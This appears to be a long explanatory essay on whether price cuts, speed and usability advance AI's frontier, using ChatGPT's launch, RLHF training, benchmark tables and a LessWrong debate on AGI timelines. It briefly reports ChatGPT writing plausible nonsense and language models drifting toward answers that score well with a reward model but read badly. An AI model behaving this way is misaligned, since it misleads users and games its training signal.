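# Whether cheaper, faster and more usable AI products advance the frontier

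## What it means for AI's frontier to move in capability, price or speed

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies can change what people do with AI without training a better system. They can charge less for an existing system, make it respond faster, or build more useful software around it. Whether such changes advance the frontier of AI matters in practice because some developers have said they will hold back from advancing it. Anthropic, for example, had a chatbot called Claude in 2022 but held off releasing it.

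A developer might promise not to push the frontier and then halve its prices. Its system can do exactly what it could do before, but a customer with a fixed budget can now use it twice as much, and for some tasks that is enough to solve a problem the customer would otherwise have abandoned. Whether the developer has kept its promise depends on what "the frontier" means, and people use the term for at least two things.

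### Two frontiers

The *capability frontier* consists of the hardest tasks that any existing AI system can do, whatever the cost. It moves when a system does something no system could do before.

The *price-performance frontier* is the best performance available at each price. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, read and write text in *tokens*, which are often parts of words, and developers usually charge per million tokens. Running a trained model to produce output is called *inference*, and its cost is separate from the cost of training. Most customers care about the *cost per task*, which depends on the price per token, the number of tokens the model uses and the number of attempts it needs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) points out that models which reason at length before answering can cost more per question even when their tokens are cheaper.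 If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small gain in score takes a hundred times as much inference, getting the best available score costs ten times as much as before.

Suppose that, on a test of 100 tasks, model A solves 60 at a price of $1 per task, model B solves 50 at $2, and model C solves 85 at $10. A buyer who cares only about price and score has no reason to choose B, because A is cheaper and scores higher. Gundlach and colleagues call a model dominated if another model scores at least as high, costs no more, and is strictly better on score or price. A and C are not dominated, so they make up the frontier. On a chart with price on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis, the frontier is a staircase that starts at $1, stays at 60 until $10, and then rises to 85. B is below the lower step.

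A price cut can move the price-performance frontier but not the capability frontier, whereas a new best model moves both. If B's developer halves its price to $1, neither frontier moves, because A still does better for the same money. A cut to 50 cents would add a new step at the left of the price-performance staircase, because no model was previously available at that price. If C's developer halves its price instead, the top step starts at $5, and anyone with between $5 and $10 to spend per task can get 85 instead of 60. None of these cuts moves the capability frontier, because C already reached 85 at $10. That frontier moves when someone releases model D, which costs $200 per task and solves tasks that the other three could not. D also adds a step at the far right of the price-performance staircase, though few people may ever pay for it.

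The frontiers also move at different speeds. Gundlach and colleagues compared prices and scores from April 2024 to November 2025 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Among models on the price-performance frontier, scores rose about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test fixed, so roughly half of the measured progress came with higher spending. The difference was much smaller on tests of mathematics and software engineering, though they had only 13 data points for software.

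Developers have adopted this vocabulary. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for GPT‑5.6 Luna, one of the company's smaller models. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) claimed that the same family of models made frontier-level performance more affordable "while also advancing the frontier of what is possible". These claims about price and capability are separate, and evidence for one does not support the other.

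A chart of price against score leaves out speed. OpenAI sells a fast mode for its larger GPT‑5.6 Sol model that is up to 2.5 times quicker at twice the price, "with no change in intelligence". On the chart, the fast mode looks strictly worse than the ordinary one because it gets the same score for double the money. Customers buy it anyway because it saves them time. When a customer is limited by a deadline rather than a budget, a faster model lets them get more done, as a cheaper model would if money were the limit.

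### One shift in efficiency, two effects

AI governance researchers have a simple model of what efficiency gains do. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) introduced it to study what would happen if AI systems needed less data to learn. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) adapted it to spending on computing power, or compute.

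Their version is p = f(i), where i is the number of dollars a developer invests in training compute and p is the resulting model's performance on some objective measure, such as its error on test data. The function f combines two conversions: hardware turns dollars into computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance. Both improve over time, so every level of investment yields more performance than it did a year earlier.

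Suppose performance rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in spending, so that $1 million buys a score of 60 and $100 million buys 80. Then someone finds a method that gets the same results for a tenth of the money. A developer with $1 million now reaches 70, and one with $100 million reaches 90. Pilz and colleagues call this gain on the same budget the *performance effect*. A score of 80 now costs $10 million instead of $100 million, so more people can afford it, which they call the *access effect*.

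Both effects come from the same upward shift of the curve. The performance effect is the higher score at a given budget, and the access effect is the smaller budget needed for a given score. Tucker and colleagues prove this from the modest assumptions that more input always improves performance and that the efficiency gain acts like a continuous increase in everyone's input. An efficiency gain that produces only one effect is therefore a special case that needs an explanation.

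One such explanation is that scores have a ceiling. If scores above 85 are impossible or useless, the richer developer in the example stops at 85 while the poorer one keeps improving, and the gap between them closes. Without a ceiling, the gap stays at 20 points, and Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors will tend to discover new capabilities first even as older ones spread. They assume at first that every developer keeps its spending constant, has equal access to new methods, and can use only models it has trained itself. When they relax the first two assumptions, the leaders' advantage looks even larger, because the biggest developers have been raising their spending fastest and can keep their methods secret. The third assumption does not hold either, but this reduces the leaders' advantage, because anyone can rent a leading model by the token.

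They also distinguish performance from capability. Measured performance climbs smoothly, whereas the ability to do a particular real-world task may appear abruptly once performance passes a threshold. A modest efficiency gain can therefore have no visible effect for a while and then make a new task possible, probably for the largest investor first.

Their model concerns the cost of training, and extending it to the price of inference works imperfectly. In the extended version, i is what a customer spends on running models and p is how well the work gets done. The access effect still holds, since the same result costs less. The performance effect holds only if spending more on inference buys a better result, which it doesn't for many tasks. For example, a model that translates a menu correctly at the first attempt gains nothing from a second. Making the largest training budget go further can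 also produce a model more capable than any before it, whereas making the largest inference budget go further may give its owner only what a somewhat larger budget would already have bought. And a developer can cut its prices by accepting a lower profit, which changes the curve for customers but not the developer's own costs.

### Two attempts or ten

The simplest way to buy better performance at inference is to let the model try again. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, attempts are independent, and the customer can check answers reliably. If p now stands for the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At $5 per attempt, a $10 budget buys two attempts and a 36% chance of success. Halving the price, as the developer in the puzzle did, would give four attempts and a 59% chance. An 80% cut, to $1, would give ten attempts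 and an 89% chance.

The model is no better than before, and a customer with $50 could already get the 89%. But for a customer with $10, a task that usually failed now usually succeeds.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) measures the same situation by cost. It divides the cost of one attempt by the success rate to get the expected cost of one correct answer. In the example, this falls from $25 before the cut to $5 after it.

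Repeated attempts with a cheap model have beaten single attempts with stronger ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems where automated tests check each fix. Five attempts per problem with a cheap model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total. One attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. With 250 attempts per problem, the cheap model reached 56%, while the best published single-attempt result at the time was 43%. These models are long out of date, but the same cost calculation still applies.

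It does rest on three conditions, and each of them often fails.

If the success rate is zero, more attempts don't help. Brown and colleagues gave Pythia models 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and none solved any. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the same problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The expected cost of a correct answer from a model that never succeeds is infinite, and an 80% price cut doesn't change that.

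Attempts can also fail together, since a model that misreads a question may misread it every time. An average success rate of 20% could mean that the model solves every task one time in five, or that it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case more attempts don't help. Real models fall somewhere in between. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines a small open model with an average success rate of 27% on problems from a mathematics test. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The rates measured for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to another model for the later attempts may not help much, since a second model in the paper tended to get stuck on the same problems.

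Someone also has to pick the right answer out of the ten. On mathematics problems without an automatic checker, Brown and colleagues found that going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the share for which common selection methods picked a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, so nearly all of the improvement was in problems where those methods still failed to pick a correct answer.

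Results with an unreliable checker fall in between. Iyengar derives a formula for a system that picks at random among the answers its checker accepts. The chance of ending up with a correct answer after N attempts is (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. This can never exceed a/s. If the checker accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones, the 20% model reaches 34% with two attempts, 69% with ten and 71% with unlimited attempts.

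Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that repeated attempts have limited value on programming tasks. Weaker models wrote more incorrect programs that passed the tests, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers also counted a penalty for each incorrect program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten even if attempts were free, so a price cut would not make further attempts worthwhile.

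AI models can now be tested on research mathematics with a nearly perfect checker. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step, and each had a budget of up to $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two problems, and the other four solved none. With further attempts, bigger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved three more. The cheapest successful attempts on those three cost $363, $405 and $617.

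Epoch AI, in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), explains that it counts spending at each developer's standard prices. So if OpenAI halved its price for Astra, the first two of those attempts would fit under the $300 cap, and the third would miss it by $8.50. Astra's score could rise from two to four with nothing changed except a price list. (It could also not rise, because one of those two problems gave way in only one attempt out of three and the other in two out of four.)

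Most of the remaining problems were still unsolved after two to five attempts each, which is too few to tell whether the success rate on them was zero or just low. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

### Four questions for each case

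The puzzle about the halved price breaks up into four questions, which can have different answers for the same product.

Strictly speaking, a price cut alone can't raise the best attainable capability, because the capability frontier ignores cost. In practice, every measurement of capability has a budget, such as the $300 cap, so a cheaper model can set a new record without being more capable. A record is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the run cost and what earlier models would have done with the same money.

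The price-performance frontier moves when a given capability gets cheaper or faster. Cost per task is the relevant figure, because a model with a lower price per token may use more tokens. Cutting the price of a dominated model may change nothing for a well-informed buyer.

*Did more people use it?* The access effect is about who can afford a capability. People who can afford it may not use it, and use can grow with no change in price, as it did when ChatGPT put an existing model in a chat window.

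*Did it speed later development?* This is the hardest question to answer, because the effect arrives late and often at a different company. Sales can pay for the next training run. Gundlach and colleagues note that developers plausibly face similar costs when they test and train new models, since some training methods need huge volumes of output from the model itself. Cheaper inference may therefore let them try more ideas. Rivals can also copy an efficient method. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published its low-cost techniques, an article in Just Security argued that American companies could apply them to much larger stocks of chips and push past existing limits, which it called a performance effect.

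For that last question, it matters why the price fell. If a developer halves its prices by accepting a lower profit margin, its rivals gain no new method, though they may feel pressure to work faster. If it halves them because each answer now takes half the compute, the developer can serve the same customers with half its machines and may use the rest to train a stronger model.

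## ChatGPT, an existing model in a chat window

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free web page where anyone could type a question and get a reply. Its model came from a family that OpenAI had been selling to programmers for months. ChatGPT is therefore the standard example of a product that changed what people did with AI without using a stronger model, although how well it fits depends on which earlier model it is compared with.

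### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, is a language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in text from the internet, and sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive a continuation.

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) traces what OpenAI did next. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT, which it released in January 2022. Separately, it trained GPT-3 on code to produce Codex. Later in 2022 it released code-davinci-002, which became the base of the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI trained that base on examples of good answers to make text-davinci-002, then trained further on human preferences to make text-davinci-003.

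The last of these came out two days before ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) reported that OpenAI described it as part of a "GPT-3.5 series". AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) called GPT-3.5 a previously unannounced update. Customers had already been using GPT-3.5 models for months, but most people first heard of GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT in the same week, which made it easy to credit the chatbot with the whole improvement.

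In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it had made ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. It called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT and offered it as a "research preview" to collect feedback.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A model trained only to predict text will continue whatever a user types. If the user types "How do I descale a kettle?", the model may answer the question or may add more household questions, since both patterns are common on the web.

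*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in InstructGPT, using a three-stage method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In the first stage, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

In the second, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The researchers used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a separate *reward model*, which gives every answer a score, r. According to these scores, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that scores 2 points higher has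 an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the third stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This stage needs no new human labels, so the researchers could use another 31,000 prompts.

The reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a language model that trains against it for too long can drift towards answers that score well and read badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty. The quantity to maximise for an answer y to a prompt x was

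r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π is the probability that the current model gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the first-stage model would have given it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the current model has become ten times likelier to give some answer, that answer loses about 2.3β from its score. The researchers also mixed in some of the original next-token training, because early versions had got worse at several standard language tests.

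OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same method, applied to conversations. Trainers wrote dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data to dialogue form and added it to these dialogues. To get rankings, it took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and asked trainers to rank them. It repeated this process several times.

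Some of ChatGPT's habits came from the raters. In its post, OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's long-windedness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of ChatGPT's makers for MIT Technology Review. One of them, Jan Leike, said nobody had deliberately added the stock phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", but raters had ranked it highly. Raters can also prefer a confident answer that is wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that this kind of training has no source of truth and that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense.

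### What the free page added

People who could not program could already try OpenAI's models on a web page called the Playground. But the Playground passed text straight to the model, so users of the older models had to learn how to phrase a prompt. They also had to pay. The price of text-davinci-002 was $20 per million tokens, according to Find AI List, a directory of AI models.

ChatGPT was free, and it used the earlier messages in a conversation, so a user could reply "shorter" or "the second one, but for children". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Heaven that users "can get to what they want by going back and forth". In this process, the model makes repeated attempts and the user checks them. Each new request can explain what was wrong with the last answer, which blind repetition can't do. This works well for a birthday poem, which the user can judge at a glance, but much less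 well for a medical question, because the user doesn't already know the answer.

ChatGPT's free page also moved the price-performance frontier, if a subsidized price counts. Users could get answers from a GPT-3.5 model for free while OpenAI paid for the computing. Software developers got a price cut three months later, on 1 March 2023, when OpenAI began selling gpt-3.5-turbo, a model tuned for chat, at $2 per million tokens, a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003.

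### Whether the model could do anything new

ChatGPT's makers did not present it as a major advance in capability. Schulman said that raw capabilities on standard benchmarks "don't actually differ substantially between the models", but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, called it "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously". He said the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. That is a slight exaggeration, since Find AI List dates text-davinci-002 to March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. InstructGPT was ten months old, but Ouyang and colleagues had built it on GPT-3. Liam Fedus, who also worked on ChatGPT, said the team hadn't wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance, though he added that the conversational data had turned out to help a great deal.

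These statements also explain how OpenAI judged the release safe. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the team did not consider ChatGPT a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already in use. Schulman reasoned that ChatGPT was fit for release as long as it was more factual and safer than the models already available. OpenAI did ask staff and outside groups to try to break it first. But the comparison with earlier models leaves out the number of users. A fault that appears once in a million conversations rarely comes up among a few thousand programmers but comes up every day among millions of people. Agarwal said afterwards that ChatGPT's popularity had made many known problems critical.

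Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed that little was new. "In terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative," he told reporters and executives in January 2023, in remarks published by ZDNet. He said that Google, Meta and half a dozen start-ups had very similar technology. Google had invented the transformer, the type of neural network that GPT-3 uses. LeCun credited RLHF to Google's DeepMind, though researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind had published the key 2017 paper together. LeCun worked for a competitor, but the published record mostly supports his argument about techniques. That argument doesn't establish what the resulting model could do, because a company can build a much better model with familiar techniques.

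Test scores are more direct evidence. *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ran the same tests on OpenAI's models, under the same settings, before the company withdrew the older ones. The earliest chat model tested dates from 1 March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, so it is an imperfect stand-in for the original.

| Test (% correct) | GPT-3 | GPT-3 tuned on instructions | GPT-3.5 base model | text-davinci-003 | Chat model, March 2023 |
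|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 34.3 | 46.7 | 69.1 | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Mixed hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | 39.1 | 38.6 | 71.6 | 69.0 | 63.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 12.1 | 15.6 | 60.2 | 59.4 | 78.2 |
| School mathematics in ten other languages (MGSM) | 2.4 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 33.7 | 53.5 |
| Short programs, first attempt (HumanEval) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 24.2 | 57.6 | 53.9 |

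GPT-3.5 was far ahead of GPT-3, and on most of these tests the big jump came with the new base model. Tuning GPT-3 on instructions raised its score on school mathematics from 12.1% to 15.6%, while the new base model scored 60.2%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the jump at least partly to training on a mixture of text and code. Someone who had last used GPT-3 in 2021 and opened ChatGPT in December 2022 was right to think the technology had improved enormously, but most of the improvement had happened by the spring of 2022, when OpenAI put the new models on sale.

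Schulman's claim concerns the smaller step from text-davinci-003 to the chat model, and the scores mostly support it. The chat model scores slightly higher on exam questions, slightly lower on programming and five points lower on mixed reasoning. The exception is mathematics, where it gains about 19 points in English and 20 in other languages. Part of that gain may have come after the launch, since OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times that winter.

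GPT-3's scores probably make it look worse than it was. Zheng and colleagues graded the text the models wrote, so a model that ignored the required format could get no credit even if it knew the answer. On one common-sense test with four options per question, GPT-3 scored 22.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Zheng and colleagues defend this grading method by arguing that following instructions is itself an important capability.

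The argument about ChatGPT depends largely on whether instruction-following is a capability. On one view, a model can do a task if some prompt gets it to, and better instruction-following only saves users the trouble of finding that prompt. On another view, a model can't usefully do a task if nobody can direct it to do so.

There is good evidence that a user skilled at prompting could get from the base model in mid-2022 most of what an ordinary user got from ChatGPT just by asking. On the same common-sense test, the untuned GPT-3.5 base model scored 39.2% with no worked examples in the prompt and 73.4% with ten, while the chat model scored 59.8% and 79.8%. In mathematics, the base model's score rose from 18.3% to 60.2% when the examples in the prompt included the reasoning behind each answer.

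InstructGPT supports the same conclusion. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when Ouyang and colleagues put a carefully chosen set of examples in front of each GPT-3 prompt. Two of them had competed to find those examples, spending an hour each experimenting. They also tried both models on tasks that were rare in the tuning data, such as answering questions about code, and wrote that GPT-3 could do them but needed more careful prompting. Contractors also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. They were judging how the models answered, so their preference doesn't show that the small model could solve harder problems.

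Programming offers the cleanest test, because an automatic check can tell whether any of a hundred attempts succeeded.

| Short programs solved (HumanEval) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 base model | 24.2% | 68.9% | 91.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 57.6% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Chat model, March 2023 | 53.9% | 72.2% | 78.7% |

RLHF raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt from about a quarter to more than half, but with a hundred attempts the untuned model did best of the three. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a transfer, in which the tuned models can solve roughly the same problems, or slightly fewer, in far fewer attempts. The tuning still helps someone who has time for only one attempt.

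The strict definition of the capability frontier ignores cost and effort. By that definition, these results suggest that ChatGPT did not move the frontier, at least in programming. Mathematics in other languages is the best candidate for a new ability, because the base model got only 7.9% even with worked examples in the prompt. However, Zheng and colleagues did not report how the base model did with a hundred attempts. Researchers call existing capability that goes unused or unnoticed an *overhang*. GPT-3.5's capability was an overhang for most of 2022, and ChatGPT let the public use it.

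### How the industry responded

OpenAI's staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account quoted by Willison (2023). OpenAI's president announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users within five days.

That million is the company's own figure. The better-known figure of 100 million users in January 2023 came from outside estimates, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). Forbes' *The AI Era Begins Right Now* (2023) estimated only "5 million-plus" early that year. The two estimates may count different things at different dates, but the gap is a reason to treat both with caution. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023.

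On 21 December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. Google did not announce one, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper's Hard Fork podcast the following March that he had not issued one himself, though he said colleagues might have used the words. Google's products are better evidence of its reaction. MIT Technology Review wrote in February 2023 that the company was speeding up the release of its chatbot, LaMDA. Google announced Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, on 6 February and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

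Google had first shown LaMDA in May 2021, so it did not have to invent a chatbot in response to ChatGPT. DeepMind had described another, Sparrow, in September 2022, and Anthropic had Claude. Meta had released two systems to the public. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’*, recalled that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 had drawn bad press in summer 2022 for incoherent and offensive remarks. That autumn, Meta withdrew the demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. A free chat window was clearly not enough by itself. Carpenter's explanation is that ChatGPT, despite its faults, had reached a certain threshold of reliability. LeCun, Meta's AI chief, said the big companies were cautious because Google and Meta "have a lot to lose by putting out systems that make stuff up", but ChatGPT's success meant that they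 could also lose by waiting.

Microsoft confirmed on 23 January 2023 that it was making a new "multibillion dollar" investment in OpenAI, but did not give an amount. The $10 billion figure came from press reports, and many later articles repeated it as fact. It is plausible, since Microsoft has since disclosed total funding commitments to OpenAI of $13 billion, including earlier investments. ChatGPT is unlikely to be the whole reason for the deal, because newspapers had already reported advanced talks in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The chatbot's popularity may have affected the size, terms or timing of the deal, but no public evidence shows which.

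The chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 matters more for the capability frontier. At the time, OpenAI said only that Bing used one of its "next-generation models". On 14 March, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running a version of it all along. Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* that OpenAI described GPT-4 as much more capable than the model behind the consumer version of ChatGPT. So the contest over chat products gave the public a stronger model, which OpenAI already had, about five weeks before its official debut.

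People dispute how much ChatGPT sped up AI development as a whole, but its immediate effect on OpenAI's own work was to both help and hinder it. Agarwal told Heaven that the company was using everything it saw in people's use of ChatGPT to develop a future model, including the prompts users had found to get round its refusals. But according to Forbes, OpenAI moved part of ChatGPT's traffic onto the supercomputer it used for training, while long-term work on its next models, including GPT-4, "took a back seat".

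## How much ChatGPT sped up AI development

One of the few attempts to put a number on ChatGPT's effect appeared in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), posted on the online forum LessWrong eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch. The post defended research on RLHF, which Paul Christiano had worked on at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021. Some people who worried about AI risk thought this research had done more harm than good, because it made AI systems more useful and profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous ones.

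His main critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong. Neither man had measured anything, and both called their figures guesses, but they explained enough of their reasoning to show where they disagreed.

### From dollars to weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, because it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano found this unreasonable. He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised OpenAI's valuation by that much, let alone investment in the company, and asked how much total AI investment Habryka expected in 2023.

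In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka estimated total AI investment at $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside organizations such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total varied from year to year by about half, or $100–250 billion, and that about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on how well AI products did. The $10 billion attributed to ChatGPT would be 8–20% of that $50–125 billion, which seemed reasonable to him for by far the biggest AI product in years.

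Much of the disagreement disappeared once Christiano realized how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. Adding $10 billion to a total of $200–500 billion is an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano was "probably happy to agree" with that. Another reader thought the total was inflated and guessed that the big technology companies would invest about $50 billion altogether. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies gives a total of $150 billion, which raises ChatGPT's share to nearly 7%.

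They still disagreed about how much sooner the money would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Investment added by ChatGPT | about $10 billion | accepts this, on a broad definition of investment |
| Increase in total AI investment | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Effect of this money on AGI, per dollar, compared with other AI money | 3–5 times as large | gives no multiplier |
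| How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |

Christiano guessed that a lasting 2–5% rise in investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that a rise in a single year would bring it forward by less than a week. A simple model gives similar numbers. Suppose progress depends only on investment, which doubles every year. A lasting boost then brings progress forward by the time investment would otherwise have taken to grow by that much, which is about a week and a half for 2% and just under four weeks for 5%. If investment grows by 50% a year instead, the range is about two and a half to six weeks. Christiano's lower figure makes sense if money has diminishing returns or if skilled people are the constraint, and he mentioned both. A boost in a single year matters less because later budgets are much larger. Christiano separately estimated a total delay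 of 1–4 weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

Habryka reached his higher figure mainly by arguing that ChatGPT's money would go more directly to AGI than most AI investment. If each dollar counts three to five times as much, Christiano's estimate of 1–2 weeks becomes 3–10, and his estimate of 1–4 weeks becomes 3–20, which includes Habryka's entire range. The multiplier alone could therefore explain the gap. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and he expected the first money to attract more.

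A multiplier that large is hard to justify. Habryka had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. If a tenth of ordinary AI investment goes to AGI research, about half of ChatGPT's extra money would have to go there to count three times as much as ordinary money, and nearly all of it would have to go there to count five times as much. The lower end seems more plausible because Google and Microsoft spent some of their money on putting chatbots into search engines, but this is still a guess, since neither company publishes these budgets.

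Christiano made another argument that would lower both estimates. He thought ChatGPT had such an effect because people had been greatly underestimating what language models could do. In his view, they would have realized this eventually, "if not now then probably at the GPT-4 release". He therefore wanted to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

OpenAI announced GPT-4 104 days after it launched ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on investors, ChatGPT started the investment boom about 15 weeks early. At an extra $10 billion a year, that comes to just under $3 billion in additional investment. If ChatGPT had no other effect, it should bring AGI forward by at most 15 weeks, and probably much less, since research was already under way.

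This limit isn't firm, because nobody knows how OpenAI would have released GPT-4 without ChatGPT. It might have sold the model only to programmers. It had offered GPT-3.5 that way for months, and most of the public ignored it. Or GPT-4 might have come out sooner, since ChatGPT's traffic took computing power away from OpenAI's longer-term work.

Habryka agreed that his estimate was not enormously far from Christiano's. After the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users, a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* raised an earlier estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. But even an accurate user count is little evidence of how much of the resulting investment would have come anyway.

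### Dividing up the credit

Christiano also objected to how Habryka assigned causes. He listed other influences on AI investment, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising effectiveness of transformers. He thought that if each got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, their combined effects would far exceed the variation they were supposed to explain.

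A reader replied that the contributions of separate causes can legitimately add up to more than the total effect. Suppose two people found a company that neither would have founded without the other. Each made a difference equal to the company's whole value, so their contributions add up to twice that value. AI investment may work in the same way. Google might have held back if OpenAI had never shown that RLHF worked, and it might also have held back under different leaders. The same billions could then be attributed to both OpenAI's demonstration and Google's leadership.

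Another reply was that when causes are independent, their variances add up, and variance is the square of an effect's typical size. If AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each typically move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Each $10 billion effect would then account for only 1% of the variance. Likewise, Habryka's $10 billion is 8–20% of the typical variation due to products but only about 0.6–4% of the variance. Habryka accepted that he had been thinking about the mathematics slightly wrongly. The correction makes his $10 billion easier to believe, since it leaves room for other causes. However, the causes on Christiano's list are plainly not independent, since Microsoft, for example, was more willing to spend on OpenAI because transformers worked.

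A developer deciding whether to release a product needs to know what will happen if it doesn't, so the founders' way of counting is right for that decision. It doesn't work for dividing responsibility for the whole boom, because several companies could each truthfully say that their release made a difference of $10 billion when the total difference was much smaller, or that it made almost no difference because a rival would have released something similar a month later.

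Christiano applied this kind of reasoning to his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In a footnote he added long afterwards to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, partly in response to comments from a reader named Oliver, he guessed that this work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period. A 0.3% speedup over four years saves a little over four days, which fits his guess that he had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

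One reader objected to this defence that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no harm but also no good. The reply was that doing something sooner or differently matters, and that this is the main effect anyone has in most of science. That is fair, but it means the benefits should be discounted as much as the harms. If his work brought the commercial use of RLHF forward by only a few days, it may not have brought forward much safety research either.

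### Whether an early shock is better than a late one

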